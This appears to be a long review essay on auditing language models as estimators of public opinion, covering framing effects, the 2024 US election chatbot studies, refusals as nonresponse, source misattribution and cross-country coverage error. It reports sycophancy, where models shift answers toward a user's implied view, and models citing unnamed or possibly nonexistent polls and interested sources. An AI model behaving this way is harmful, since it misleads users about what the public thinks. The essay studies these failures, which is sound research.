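Few studies compare how strongly models and people react. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does so using published experiments in which people read differently framed news items about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. It simulated 400 respondents for each version. The framing shifted people's answers on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It shifted the answers of simulated respondents with ordinary demographic descriptions by 0.64 standard deviations in a Qwen model and 0.45 in a Gemma model. On a yes–no question that divides people evenly, 0.10 standard deviations is 5 percentage points and 0.64 is 32 points.

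The Qwen model's pattern of effects was close to the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.85, so the model would probably have passed a test of direction alone. The study's richer descriptions of respondents reduced the overreaction to between 0.31 and 0.48 standard deviations, still several times too large. Models can also react too little to wording, as the preference-trained models of 2023 often did. An auditor should therefore check the size of a model's shift as well as its direction.

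Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, compared wording with the other choices a researcher makes. They listed 2,592 defensible combinations of model, persona, question framing, system instructions, randomness setting and number of worked examples. They then ran 600 specifications across six models, with simulated respondents answering three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance in the answers, and the choice of model came next with 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

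Some of that 16% may be variance an auditor wants to see, because people also answer gun-control questions differently when the framing changes. Only a split-ballot experiment with the same framings could show how much. The gap between parties is easier to judge because the survey measured it. The model's gap had the right sign under at least 83% of specifications on every question, but on the well-posed questions it was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the gap among real respondents.

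A prompt that makes a model's answers match individual respondents better can make its overall percentages less accurate. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the same six facts about each of 340 real people and changed only the prompt's layout and style. Formal, record-style prompts brought Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety into closer agreement with those of the individual respondents. They also moved its overall distribution further from the survey's, which didn't happen with the other two models. Someone who wants accurate percentages should therefore choose a prompt by testing how accurate its percentages are on the model they intend to use.

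### Different questionnaires, different politics

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the frequently reported finding that language models lean left. Inferring from that lean that a model will overstate public support for left-wing policies calls for even more caution. Barmettler gave 66 models the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, which matches Swiss voters with candidates, and asked a smaller group of leading models about 48 real Swiss referenda. Both exercises asked for the model's own position.

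For the eight leading models with usable referendum answers, a model's political position on the questionnaire didn't predict its referendum votes. On the questionnaire, the models agreed more with parties further to the left. The average correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77, but on the referenda it was +0.34. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

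The Smartvote and referendum exercises differ in several ways at once, so comparing them isn't a controlled wording experiment. The Smartvote questions asked about general proposals, used a four-point scale and came with arguments for and against. The referendum questions concerned specific laws, required a yes or no and, in the main comparison, came with only a short summary. Barmettler thinks the contrast between general aims and concrete trade-offs matters most. This is plausible, but the design can't isolate that effect.

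Grok rejected 94% of the proposals and Mistral 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This tendency to say "no" is the reverse of acquiescence, and it would have made both models look conservative on a questionnaire whose left-wing answers were mostly "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) can detect such a tendency because it phrases each question in five ways, including one in which "no" signals agreement. A model that merely prefers one of the words will therefore give contradictory answers.

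### Rewording a request for percentages

No published study appears to have given a model both versions of a question from a split-ballot experiment, asked for the population's percentages each time, and compared the shift with the one among human respondents. The closest evidence comes from Bang and colleagues, who reworded their instruction to the models but not the survey questions. By the distinction above, that rewording should not change the models' answers.

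Changing the instruction made little difference for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2's errors under the two instructions had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.95 between two runs of the same instruction. The corresponding figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 0.93 and 0.94. Smaller models were less consistent across the two instructions, with correlations of 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.82 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

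Even high correlations leave room for visible differences. If two sets of answers have errors of the same average squared size *G* and a correlation of ρ, the average squared distance between them is

$$2(1-\rho)G$$

For Claude Fable 5.2, *G* is about 0.028, which gives roughly 0.0034. On a yes-no question, that is a typical change of 4 percentage points, nearly all of which would also occur if the user repeated the same request. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which has larger errors, the same calculation gives a change of 10 to 11 points. Bang and colleagues didn't publish a repeat run for Haiku, so some of that change may also be variation between identical requests. Rephrasing a request to a small model could easily change whether it reports a majority.

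In their 2025 study of stated distributions, Liu and colleagues tested answer order by shuffling the options. For each model, the countries' alignment scores before and after shuffling had correlations between 0.966 and 0.997. The correlation could have stayed near 1 even if shuffling had moved the model's percentages and made its match with every country slightly worse. The check therefore supports the ranking of countries but provides little evidence about whether shuffling would have changed "56% support" to "50% support".

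The same study also varied the language of the prompt. In one version, the researchers told the models to answer as people from a named country would and to give the distribution of answers. Switching from English to Chinese raised the average alignment score for China from 0.836 to 0.859, and switching to German raised the average for Germany from 0.861 to 0.877. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 0.828 to 0.873 on China, while GPT-5 gained only 0.003 on China and almost nothing on Germany.

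An adult population doesn't change its views because a foreigner asks about them in English, so most of this sensitivity is unwanted, even though it brought the figures closer to the survey. Part of it could be legitimate, because the Chinese prompts used the wording that Chinese respondents had read, and translation changes the wording. To separate the effect of the question's wording from that of the request's language, an auditor can quote the survey question in its original language and write only the surrounding request in English.

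Tests of models' own opinions show the same mixture of stable and unstable models. In Barmettler's referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, while Mistral did so on 50%. Wording and language can also interact. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared economic positions in Spanish and English. One of five models showed a robust shift in a consistent direction with the official questionnaire, and four did with a paraphrased version. An auditor who tested a single wording in each language could get either result.

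### When the user has a view

Users often reveal what they think when they ask about public opinion. One might write "I can't stand the sugar tax. How many people support it?" Another might ask "Why do most people oppose the sugar tax?", which assumes that a majority does. The population is the same in each case, so a supporter, an opponent and a user who gives no opinion should all get the same percentages. The correct shift in the model's estimates is zero, so auditors don't need a human experiment to set the target.

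There is still reason to expect a shift, because people may rate agreement highly, and preference training would then reward it. AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robots. Their answers often changed when the phrasing implied a view, although the facts stayed the same. Models that were accurate on each version separately could still be inconsistent between versions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured models' own political positions. Phrasing that favored one side of an issue moved them toward that side by an average of 0.74 points on the study's scale, and phrasing that opposed a side moved them away from it by 0.23.

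Neither study asked what share of a population holds an opinion, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much a model's estimate of that share changes when the user reveals a view. Such an experiment would be simple to run. *FramingQA* puts the slant in the question, in a statement before a neutral question, or in both, and an auditor could do the same with the sugar tax. Every prompt has to name the target population. Otherwise, when a user says "everyone I know hates this tax", the model may reasonably take the question to be about people like that user.

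An auditor who asks a question once as a supporter and once as an opponent also has to ask it neutrally, because the average of the two slanted answers matches the neutral answer only if the model shifts equally toward both sides. With the shifts in *Framing the Narrative*, the average would still be about 0.26 points from the neutral answer.

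## Observation of deployed chatbots: the 2024 US election and refusals to answer

From July 23 to November 12, 2024, researchers put a fixed list of questions to a dozen language models almost every day and kept the replies. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, wrote 573 questions about the presidential race and asked each in 22 ways, some with an added line such as "I am a Democrat". Some of the questions concerned candidates, issues and voting procedures, but the largest group, with 164 questions, asked for stated distributions. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would give each answer to an exit-poll question after the election. (An exit poll questions people who have just voted.)

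Eight of the twelve models answered from their training alone. Perplexity's model searched the web by itself, and Cen and colleagues attached a Google search tool to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which each count twice in the twelve, once with search and once without. They sent all the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, not the chatbot apps that voters used. Companies add instructions and safety rules to their apps, so ChatGPT may have given voters different answers from the ones the researchers collected. They had considered using the apps, but the apps limited the number of questions per user, and earlier chats could have affected later replies.

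Some models' answers changed during the campaign even though the models had no web access and the researchers had set randomness to zero. GPT-4o's answers shifted on October 2, when OpenAI began serving a newer version under the same name. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on September 3, and nobody outside the companies knows why. The changes were mostly small, but an auditor who tests a commercial model should record the date of the test, as a pollster does.

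### Figures that contradict each other

Cen and colleagues asked for separate predictions for all voters, Harris voters, Trump voters and Biden voters, keeping the Biden questions after he left the race. Apart from a few supporters of minor candidates, all voters belong to one of the candidates' groups, so the overall figure has to lie between the lowest and highest group figures. GPT-4o's overall figure sometimes fell outside that range. For example, it predicted that a smaller share of all voters than of any of the three groups would expect a better life for the next generation.

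Where the overall figure did fall within the range, the researchers worked out what mix of voters it implied. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters will give some answer. Those figures are consistent only if Trump gets 60% of the vote. GPT-4o's figures implied an electorate closer to Harris's voters on education, immigration and climate change, but closer to Trump's voters on how well the federal government was working. A single electorate can't be both, so the researchers could tell without a reference survey that some of the figures were wrong.

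### Harris too high, Trump unclear

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) took two questions from this record, one on whether voters' opinion of Kamala Harris is favorable or unfavorable and the same question about Donald Trump. The answer options were "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". They compared the models' percentages with five polls conducted between late July and late October by Ipsos, ABC News/Ipsos, Quinnipiac University, Gallup and CNN.

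Nine of the twelve models gave usable figures for Harris, and all nine, averaged over time, put her favorable share higher than the polls did. The median was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were above 80%. For Trump the errors were smaller, and the models' estimates were within about 10 points of one another. They were lower than Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures but higher than those from the other three polls.

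"All nine" refers to averages, and single replies could be quite different. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favorable, 51% unfavorable and 7% "Omit" for Harris, which was less favorable than the polls of the time.

The study also provides less evidence than its hundred-odd days of questioning suggest. It tests one question per candidate, and many models repeated the same reply for days, so the days aren't independent tests. The study counts two of the nine models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, twice, once with search and once without. None of the models is newer than mid-2024.

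### How much of the gap the mismatches explain

The models' figures and the polls don't measure quite the same thing. The models had to predict the answers of voters in a later exit poll. The benchmark polls were taken weeks or months earlier and covered adults, registered voters or likely voters. Parikh and colleagues also had to match the models' "Omit" with the polls' "haven't heard enough" and refusals. Any of these differences could create a gap between the models' figures and the polls even if the model made no error.

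Published polls show roughly how large that gap could be. Two of the benchmarks, ABC News/Ipsos' *Election Contest Stays Competitive; Convention Bounce Is a No-Show* (2024) and Quinnipiac University's *Harris and Trump Neck and Neck as RFK Jr. Exits Presidential Race* (2024), ran on the same five days in August. The table adds polls by Marist Poll (2024) and Fox News (2024), which the study didn't use, and the preliminary exit poll that Reuters reported on election day.

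| Poll | Dates in 2024 | People covered | Harris favorable | Harris favorable, among those with an opinion | Trump favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | August 1–4 | Adults | 46% | 49% | 44% |
| ABC News/Ipsos | August 23–27 | Adults | 46% | 52% | 33% |
| Quinnipiac University | August 23–27 | Likely voters | 47% | 50% | 46% |
| Fox News | September 13–16 | Registered voters | 49% | 49% | 46% |
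| Exit poll (Reuters) | November 5 | Voters | 48% | 49% | 44% |

The choice of population matters little for Harris. In the Marist sample, 46% of adults, 47% of registered voters and 48% of those definitely planning to vote had a favorable impression of her. The survey date matters more, mainly because her rating was lower in July. Marist found 40% that month and 46% in early August, after she had replaced Biden, while Quinnipiac University found 47% in both August and September.

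"Omit" could account for somewhat more of the gap between the models and the polls. A model that treats it as an empty category will spread people without an opinion over the other two answers. Spreading them the same way in the polls raises Harris's share to between 49% and 52%. Adding 2 points to the highest figure for the difference between adults and voters gives 54%, which is generous because voters are also more likely to have an opinion. The median model was 6 points above that, and the two highest were at least 26 points above.

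The exit poll is the better comparison because it is what the models had to predict. It found 48% favorable, so the median model was about 12 points too high. (Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Presidential Election Exit Poll Favorability... Harris 46% vs Trump 42%* gives CNN's preliminary figure as 46%.) If we allow 4 points for errors that all the surveys might share, as in the sugar-tax example, 8 points of the gap remain.

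The models did have to forecast, and a careful forecaster in July could have missed by several points. But the overestimate persisted in weekly averages through the campaign, and the high figures were hard to square with any close race. In the Marist poll, 89% of Harris's supporters and 4% of Trump's had a favorable impression of her. If *w* is her share of the two-candidate vote, her favorable share is

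$$89w + 4(1-w)$$

For this to reach 60%, she would need 66% of the vote. For 80%, she would need 89%.

The result for Trump is much less informative. ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac questioned people on the same days and got 33% and 46%, a difference far outside both margins of error. A model that stated 40% would have been 7 points too high by one poll and 6 points too low by the other, so the change in the sign of its error comes from the polls. Population is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because Marist's figures for Trump differed by only 1 point between adults and definite voters, and AP-NORC's *Voters have a more positive view of Harris than Trump* (2024) found only 37% favorable among registered voters. Wording may matter more, because ABC News/Ipsos asked for people's impression of Trump "as a person", and some of those who liked him as a politician may not have given a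 favorable answer. The same wording hardly affected Harris, whose figures in the two polls were 1 point apart.

Parikh and colleagues also report that web search didn't consistently bring the figures closer to the polls. That finding is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, because Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable Harris figure without search. The search tool was improvised, and Cen and colleagues had cut every reply off after 128 tokens to save money, so many replies from the models with search ended before they reached an answer. Adding search in this way didn't remove the bias in 2024, but the study is weak evidence about assistants with search built in.

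(Truncation could also cause processing error. Parikh and colleagues rescaled figures that didn't add up to 100%, and a reply that broke off after "Favorable: 48%" would become 100% favorable. They kept only models whose replies gave a valid distribution, which should prevent most such cases, and the raw replies are public for anyone who wants to check.)

### Refusals as nonresponse

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (without search) gave no usable percentages for either candidate. Claude 3 Haiku gave percentages for Trump but not for Harris, and one of its typical replies was that it aimed to avoid partisan predictions. The models in the comparison are therefore a selected group. Parikh and colleagues point out that these models may be the ones that most readily give confident figures, and possibly the most overconfident.

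Pollsters can calculate how much the people who didn't answer could change a result, and the same calculation works for models. All nine models that answered overestimated Harris, so at least nine of the twelve would have done so if all had answered. The median of all twelve would also have been above the polls, because even if the three missing estimates were the lowest, the sixth and seventh, which determine the median, would still come from the nine that were too high. The refusals therefore can't reverse the direction of the typical error, but they could make it look larger than it would have been with all twelve answers.

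Accuracy scores are more fragile. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions about public opinion. The model answers 80, and 56 of the answers are close to the reference survey. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 70%. If none of the 20 missing answers would have been close, its accuracy over all the questions is 56%, and if all of them would have been, it is 76%. In general, if the model answers a share *a* of the questions and a share *c* of those answers are close, its accuracy over all questions lies between

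$$ac \quad\text{and}\quad ac+(1-a)$$

The distance between the bounds is the refusal rate. Asking the answered questions again won't reduce it.

Suppose a second model answers all 100 questions and 65 of its answers are close. The first model looks better, at 70% against 65%, but 65% lies within the first model's bounds. If the first model refused the harder questions and would have got only 6 of those 20 right, its accuracy on all 100 would have been 62%.

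The first model gave 56 close answers, 24 bad ones and 20 refusals, while the second gave 65 close answers and 35 bad ones. A user who would rather get no figure than a wrong one could reasonably choose the first. An auditor should publish all three counts, since a single percentage cannot show both the bad answers and the refusals.

Refusals vary by topic and product. On factual questions about the 2024 UK general election, Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered and was right 78% of the time, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. When Cen and colleagues asked models to judge which candidate best fitted a description, the models avoided choosing more often for "weak" or "ethical" than for "tenacious" or "popular". If models also avoid the more sensitive questions about public opinion,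 scores based only on their answers will leave out the questions on which an error matters most.

Pollsters try again with people who didn't respond, and an auditor can similarly ask a refused question in another form. This may produce a figure, since many of the models that wouldn't predict the winner in 2024 still gave percentages for exit-poll questions. If the figures obtained this way are clearly worse than the rest, the upper bound is too optimistic.

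Recording the reason given for a refusal also helps, because a rule against election forecasts and outdated information about who is running need different fixes. Parikh and colleagues suspect deliberate safety rules, which is plausible, since both Google and OpenAI had announced special care with election questions. But some replies suggested outdated information instead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares by gender, its replies before September 3 included the claim that Harris was not the Democratic nominee, although she had been since August. If nobody has polled a question, declining to give a percentage may be the right answer.

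### Old polls, single polls and wrong sources

The figure itself can also be out of date. On August 14 and many other days, Gemini 1.0 Pro without search replied that according to "a recent poll", 40% of voters thought the Democratic candidate would handle the economy best and 35% the Republican. It named neither the pollster nor the candidates. The model had no web access, so the poll was either an old one from its training text or didn't exist, and a user could not find out which.

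With search, the same model did name the candidates. In mid-September it replied that, according to a recent poll, most voters believed Harris would handle the economy better than Trump. Within days it was also saying that voters were split. In late August, Quinnipiac had found that likely voters preferred Trump on the economy by 52% to 46%, and ABC News/Ipsos had found that adults trusted him more on it by 46% to 38%. Another poll may well have had Harris ahead, but one poll isn't enough to support a claim about "most voters" when two careful polls found the opposite.

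A search-based answer can mislead even when the assistant copies a good poll correctly. An assistant that found Marist's July poll in mid-August would have reported that 40% of adults had a favorable impression of Harris, 6 points below Marist's newer figure. If it had looked up Trump's favorability at the end of August, it might have told one user that a third of Americans viewed him favorably and another that nearly half of likely voters did. In each case, the handling error would be zero and all the error would come from the evidence. The assistant can make such answers less misleading by giving the pollster, dates, population and question wording, and by reporting more than one poll when polls disagree.

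The best evidence on 2026 assistants concerns news facts rather than polls. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six assistants with built-in search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports over two weeks in February. The four best were right more than 90% of the time. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the assistant retrieved the wrong source or found nothing relevant. When it had the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. If the same pattern holds for questions about polls, an assistant is more likely to find the wrong poll than to misread the right one.

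Poll questions are probably harder than the BBC questions, though, because each BBC question was based on one article, while a search for support for a sugar tax can return a dozen polls that all look relevant. Users who want a percentage also don't supply five answer options, and when Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy fell by an average of 16% to 17%. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a false detail to the question. Models that scored between 88% and 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. A user who misremembers a poll and asks why support for the tax has "fallen to 30%" may well get an explanation of a fall that never happened.

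Chatbots often misattribute information when they answer questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of the replies misrepresented the news. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its replies and some form of misattribution in 72%, according to Tech Brew (2025). Misattribution is a particular problem in an audit of poll figures, because an auditor who subtracts the cited poll's figure from the assistant's measures the wrong thing if the assistant's number came from another poll.

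### What the Forum AI audit measured

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and press reports led with the finding that 90% of answers about elections failed. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a response failed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The failure rate is therefore not the share of answers that were false, since an answer with the right percentage could fail because of one of its links.

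About 30% of the 12,542 responses on all topics contained a factual error. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. For questions about elections it was nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. About one response in three contained an error in a group of voting-related topics that included public opinion, election procedures, Iran, the economy and AI. Forum AI's account gives no separate rate for public opinion. Even a separate rate wouldn't show how often the percentages were wrong or by how much, because a response counted as wrong if it contained a single error of any kind.

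Forum AI used AI judges for the grading, after adjusting them until they agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time. With 14% disagreement, the judges' mistakes could account for much of a low error rate like ChatGPT's, or could have left some real errors undetected. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

One of the audit's examples concerns public opinion. Asked about liberals' views on gun regulations, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online seller of firearms products that runs a blog. Better answers to the same question relied on sources such as Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac. This is only one example, but it shows that a search can return an interested party's page instead of a careful poll.

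No published test appears to have asked 2026 assistants for poll percentages with search turned on and then checked the polls they cited. Bang and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of 2026, but without search. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on questions about how to vote, and found that accuracy was improving but answers were incomplete and inconsistent. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) also examined answers to voters' questions rather than poll figures.

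Error rates like Forum AI's also lack a comparison with what users would otherwise have done. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. The statements were about issues such as immigration and climate change, and the experiment didn't test what participants thought other people believed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users would be better informed without the chatbot.

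### Several causes fit the Harris error

Parikh and colleagues offer several explanations for the Harris error. The training text may overrepresent media and online communities that liked her. Harris had become a presidential candidate only in July 2024, so the models may have had little information about her compared with a decade of reporting about Trump. Safety training may have pushed the models toward answers that seem less risky. The models may also have produced a plausible story about the campaign instead of an estimate. The first explanation would be a kind of coverage error and the safety training a kind of processing error, but each could produce the same 60%.

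Parikh and colleagues caution against reading the pattern as the left-wing lean it resembles, partly because a general lean should also have produced a clearer error for Trump.

Cen and colleagues asked the same question about Biden, so the existing data could narrow the possible explanations a little. If the models favored Democrats in general, Biden's favorable share should also be well above the polls, which had him at 42% in Quinnipiac's August survey. If the models erred because Harris was new as a candidate, Biden's share should be closer to the polls. Parikh and colleagues' analysis covers only Harris and Trump.

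GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had two of the largest errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model from the same company, was among the closest to the polls. An explanation based only on what people write online would have to account for this difference. But the three models differ in size, training text and later training, so comparing their answers can't show which of these factors mattered. Only OpenAI could test this in these models, by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed.

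## Cross-country comparisons: whose opinions are missing

One possible cause of the Harris error was that some voters' views appeared more often than others' in the training text. This uneven coverage is hard to study in a single country. Countries differ widely in how many of their people write online, so comparing them can show whether models are less accurate about countries where fewer people do.

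The size of a coverage error depends on how many people are missing and how differently they think. If a share *q* of the population is missing from the evidence, then

$$\text{covered} - \text{everyone} = q \times (\text{covered} - \text{missing})$$

where each word stands for support in that group. Suppose 60% of internet users and 40% of people offline support the sugar tax. If 60% of the country is offline, true support is 48%, and an estimate from internet users alone is 12 points too high. If only 5% are offline, the same difference of opinion causes an error of 1 point. So if models infer opinion from online text, their errors should grow as internet use falls, provided that people offline think differently.

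### Beliefs about climate action in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, looked for this pattern in 125 countries. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which is among the strongest models of 2026. Their reference was the Global Climate Change Survey, part of the 2021/22 Gallup World Poll, which questioned 129,902 people, typically about 1,000 per country. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many others in their country they thought would do so.

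The models had to estimate the average answer to the second question. The correct answer for Argentina is therefore Argentines' average estimate of how many Argentines are willing to pay (a second-order belief), not the share who are willing. Each model gave a single percentage for the whole population rather than answering as a described person, so the output is close to a stated distribution.

The prompt came in eight versions, from the country's name alone to a paragraph of statistics on age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature. Some versions also gave the share of people who had said they were willing to pay. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

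| Information in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Name and actual willingness | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| All the information | 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

(The last row averages over repeated random fifths of the countries, so that the models could be compared with ordinary regressions trained on the other four fifths. The regressions were off by 4.7 to 4.8 points.)

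Providing the real willingness improved Claude's and Llama's estimates of believed willingness but worsened GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's, because theirs stayed too close to the real figure. In the survey, real and believed willingness differed by an average of 28.7 points. With all the information provided, the average gap was 15.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 14.2 for Gemini, 24.0 for Llama and 27.3 for Claude.

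A simple baseline for judging these errors is to subtract the average gap from each country's real willingness. The survey's gaps had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across countries, so this baseline would be off by about 7 points if the gaps are roughly bell-shaped. Claude's error was about 2 points smaller than the baseline's, Llama's was slightly smaller or about the same depending on the prompt, and the other two models' errors were about twice the baseline's. Powdthavee and Geiger also report a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's gaps and the survey's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both gaps are calculated from the real willingness, which the prompt supplied.

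All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries with less internet use. Internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in errors between countries, and GDP per person for 11% to 27%. Gemini's accuracy fell most steeply.

Missing text would produce this decline, but so could a tendency to understate gaps of any size. The survey's gaps were smaller in rich countries, at 13 points in France compared with 44 in Guinea. A model that halves every gap will be off by about 6 points in France and 22 in Guinea, even if it has equally little information about both. GPT-4o mini and Gemini did roughly halve the average gap, so this could explain part of their decline. It is a weaker explanation for Claude, whose average gap was nearly right.

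### Whether the models remembered the survey

The survey's results came out in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash have training data that ends later, so they may have been trained on the results. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, although Powdthavee and Geiger at one point list it among the models trained after the release. When only the country was named, GPT-4o mini was off by 9.0 points and Claude by 7.6, so a model could get fairly close without having been trained on the results. Gemini did worst, although its training data is the most recent.

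The prompts told the models to ignore any statistics they had memorized, but nobody can be sure that a model complies. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore changed the information in the prompts and measured how the errors changed. They put poor countries' names on rich countries' statistics and vice versa, reasoning that a model relying on memory would base its answer on the name. This changed errors by less than 1 point. They also replaced the real willingness figure with 15% in countries where most people were willing and with 75% elsewhere. Errors rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama, which suggests that these models used the figure in the prompt.

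Claude was the most accurate model, yet oddly its errors rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Most people were willing in 114 of the 125 countries, so for nearly all of them the prompt now gave a figure of 15% when the true one was usually well over half. A model that reasoned from that figure should have made large errors. Claude apparently relied on something else. Since swapping names also made little difference, it may have started from a general idea of what people everywhere believe.

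A model could have such an idea from memory. Powdthavee and Geiger think the models are unlikely to have seen the national figures, which were available only in a chart and on an interactive website. But Big Think republished a chart of believed and actual willingness with the countries labeled, and Our World in Data's *Share that think people in their country should act to tackle climate* (2026) has country data for another question in the survey. A model wouldn't need the national figures anyway, because news reports such as *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024) gave the worldwide willingness and said that people underestimate it. A model that remembered the worldwide gap and applied it everywhere would do about as well as the subtraction baseline, and a test for recall of particular countries wouldn't detect this.

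Powdthavee and Geiger acknowledge that they can't fully rule out retrieval from training data. They also tested the models on 24 questions about US climate policy. Llama was off by 3.7 points, Claude by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini by 17.0, while Gemini produced no figures. Those questions came from earlier research on the same kind of misjudgment, so this test can't fully rule out retrieval either. The study is decent evidence that some models can estimate misjudgments about climate action, which researchers have written about for years. It is much weaker evidence for subjects on which nobody has compared beliefs with opinions.

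### When a model reports the belief as the fact

Worldwide, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income, but on average people believed that only 43% of others would. The average guess was too low in every one of the 125 countries. (The gap is 26 points here and about 29 if people who left either question unanswered are excluded.)

A user who asks whether most people would pay needs the 69% figure. But much writing about public opinion consists of people's remarks about one another, such as "nobody is going to pay for that". A model that has learned from these remarks may wrongly answer 43%, which is people's estimate of the share who would pay.

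This error is closer to measurement error, since the evidence comes from the right people but bears on a different question. It isn't a coverage error, because text from a perfect cross-section of the population would still contain the misjudgment.

How likely a model is to make this error depends partly on why people misjudge each other. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey in which 67% supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess of that share was 37%. Even Democrats guessed far too low. In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate support from the views of those they know. If they mix mainly with like-minded others, opponents of the tax underestimate support, but supporters *overestimate* it. Supporters would guess too low only if they associated disproportionately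 with opponents, which is hard to believe.

Adding media that overrepresent opposition to climate policy produced realistic guesses. But Landgren and colleagues' earlier study of US television found no clear overall tilt against climate policy, because some channels were overwhelmingly critical and others overwhelmingly favorable. So there is no reason to assume that the news text a language model learns from is skewed in the same way as people's beliefs, and a model could estimate support for the tax correctly even where the public misjudges it.

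There is a simple way to find out which figure a model reports. An auditor asks two questions, in separate conversations:

> What percentage of adults in the United States support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies?

> If you asked adults in the United States to guess that percentage, what would their average guess be?

The auditor then compares each reply with both survey results.

| Stated support | Stated average guess | Likely reading |
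|---|---|---|
| About 67% | About 37% | The model keeps the two apart |
| About 37% | About 37% | It reports the belief as the fact |
| About 67% | About 67% | It knows the support but assumes people judge it correctly |
| About 50% | About 50% | It may only be hedging |

The conversations have to be separate because a model may move its second figure closer to the first, as GPT-4o mini and Gemini did when they were given the real willingness figure.

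For replies that fall in between, a useful measure is how far the stated support has moved from the truth toward the belief:

$$\frac{67-\text{stated support}}{67-37}$$

The result is 0 if the model matches real support and 1 if it matches the belief. A reply of 52% gives 0.5.

One question isn't enough, because a model that understates support for every policy would also score above 0 here. The set should include subjects on which people guess too high, such as support for political violence, which Landgren and colleagues mention. A model that repeats people's beliefs will overestimate support for political violence and underestimate support for the carbon tax. A model that hedges toward 50% will err in the same directions, so the most useful questions are those like the carbon tax, where the truth (67%) and the belief (37%) lie on opposite sides of 50%, because hedging can't pull an estimate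 past 50%.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Powdthavee and Geiger asked their models only for the believed figure. Asking the same models a second question about the same countries would have completed the test.

The nearest results concern simulated people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 252 Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes. A model playing a typical Republican scored 3.08, measured by token probabilities, and Democrats' own guesses about Republicans were even further off, apparently in the same direction. The model also portrayed the typical Democrat as greener than real Democrats were (4.58 against 4.15), so it may just have exaggerated the difference between the parties. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) examines whether simulated partisans can reproduce real partisans'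 misjudgments of each other. A model could imitate these misjudgments well and still answer factual questions correctly.

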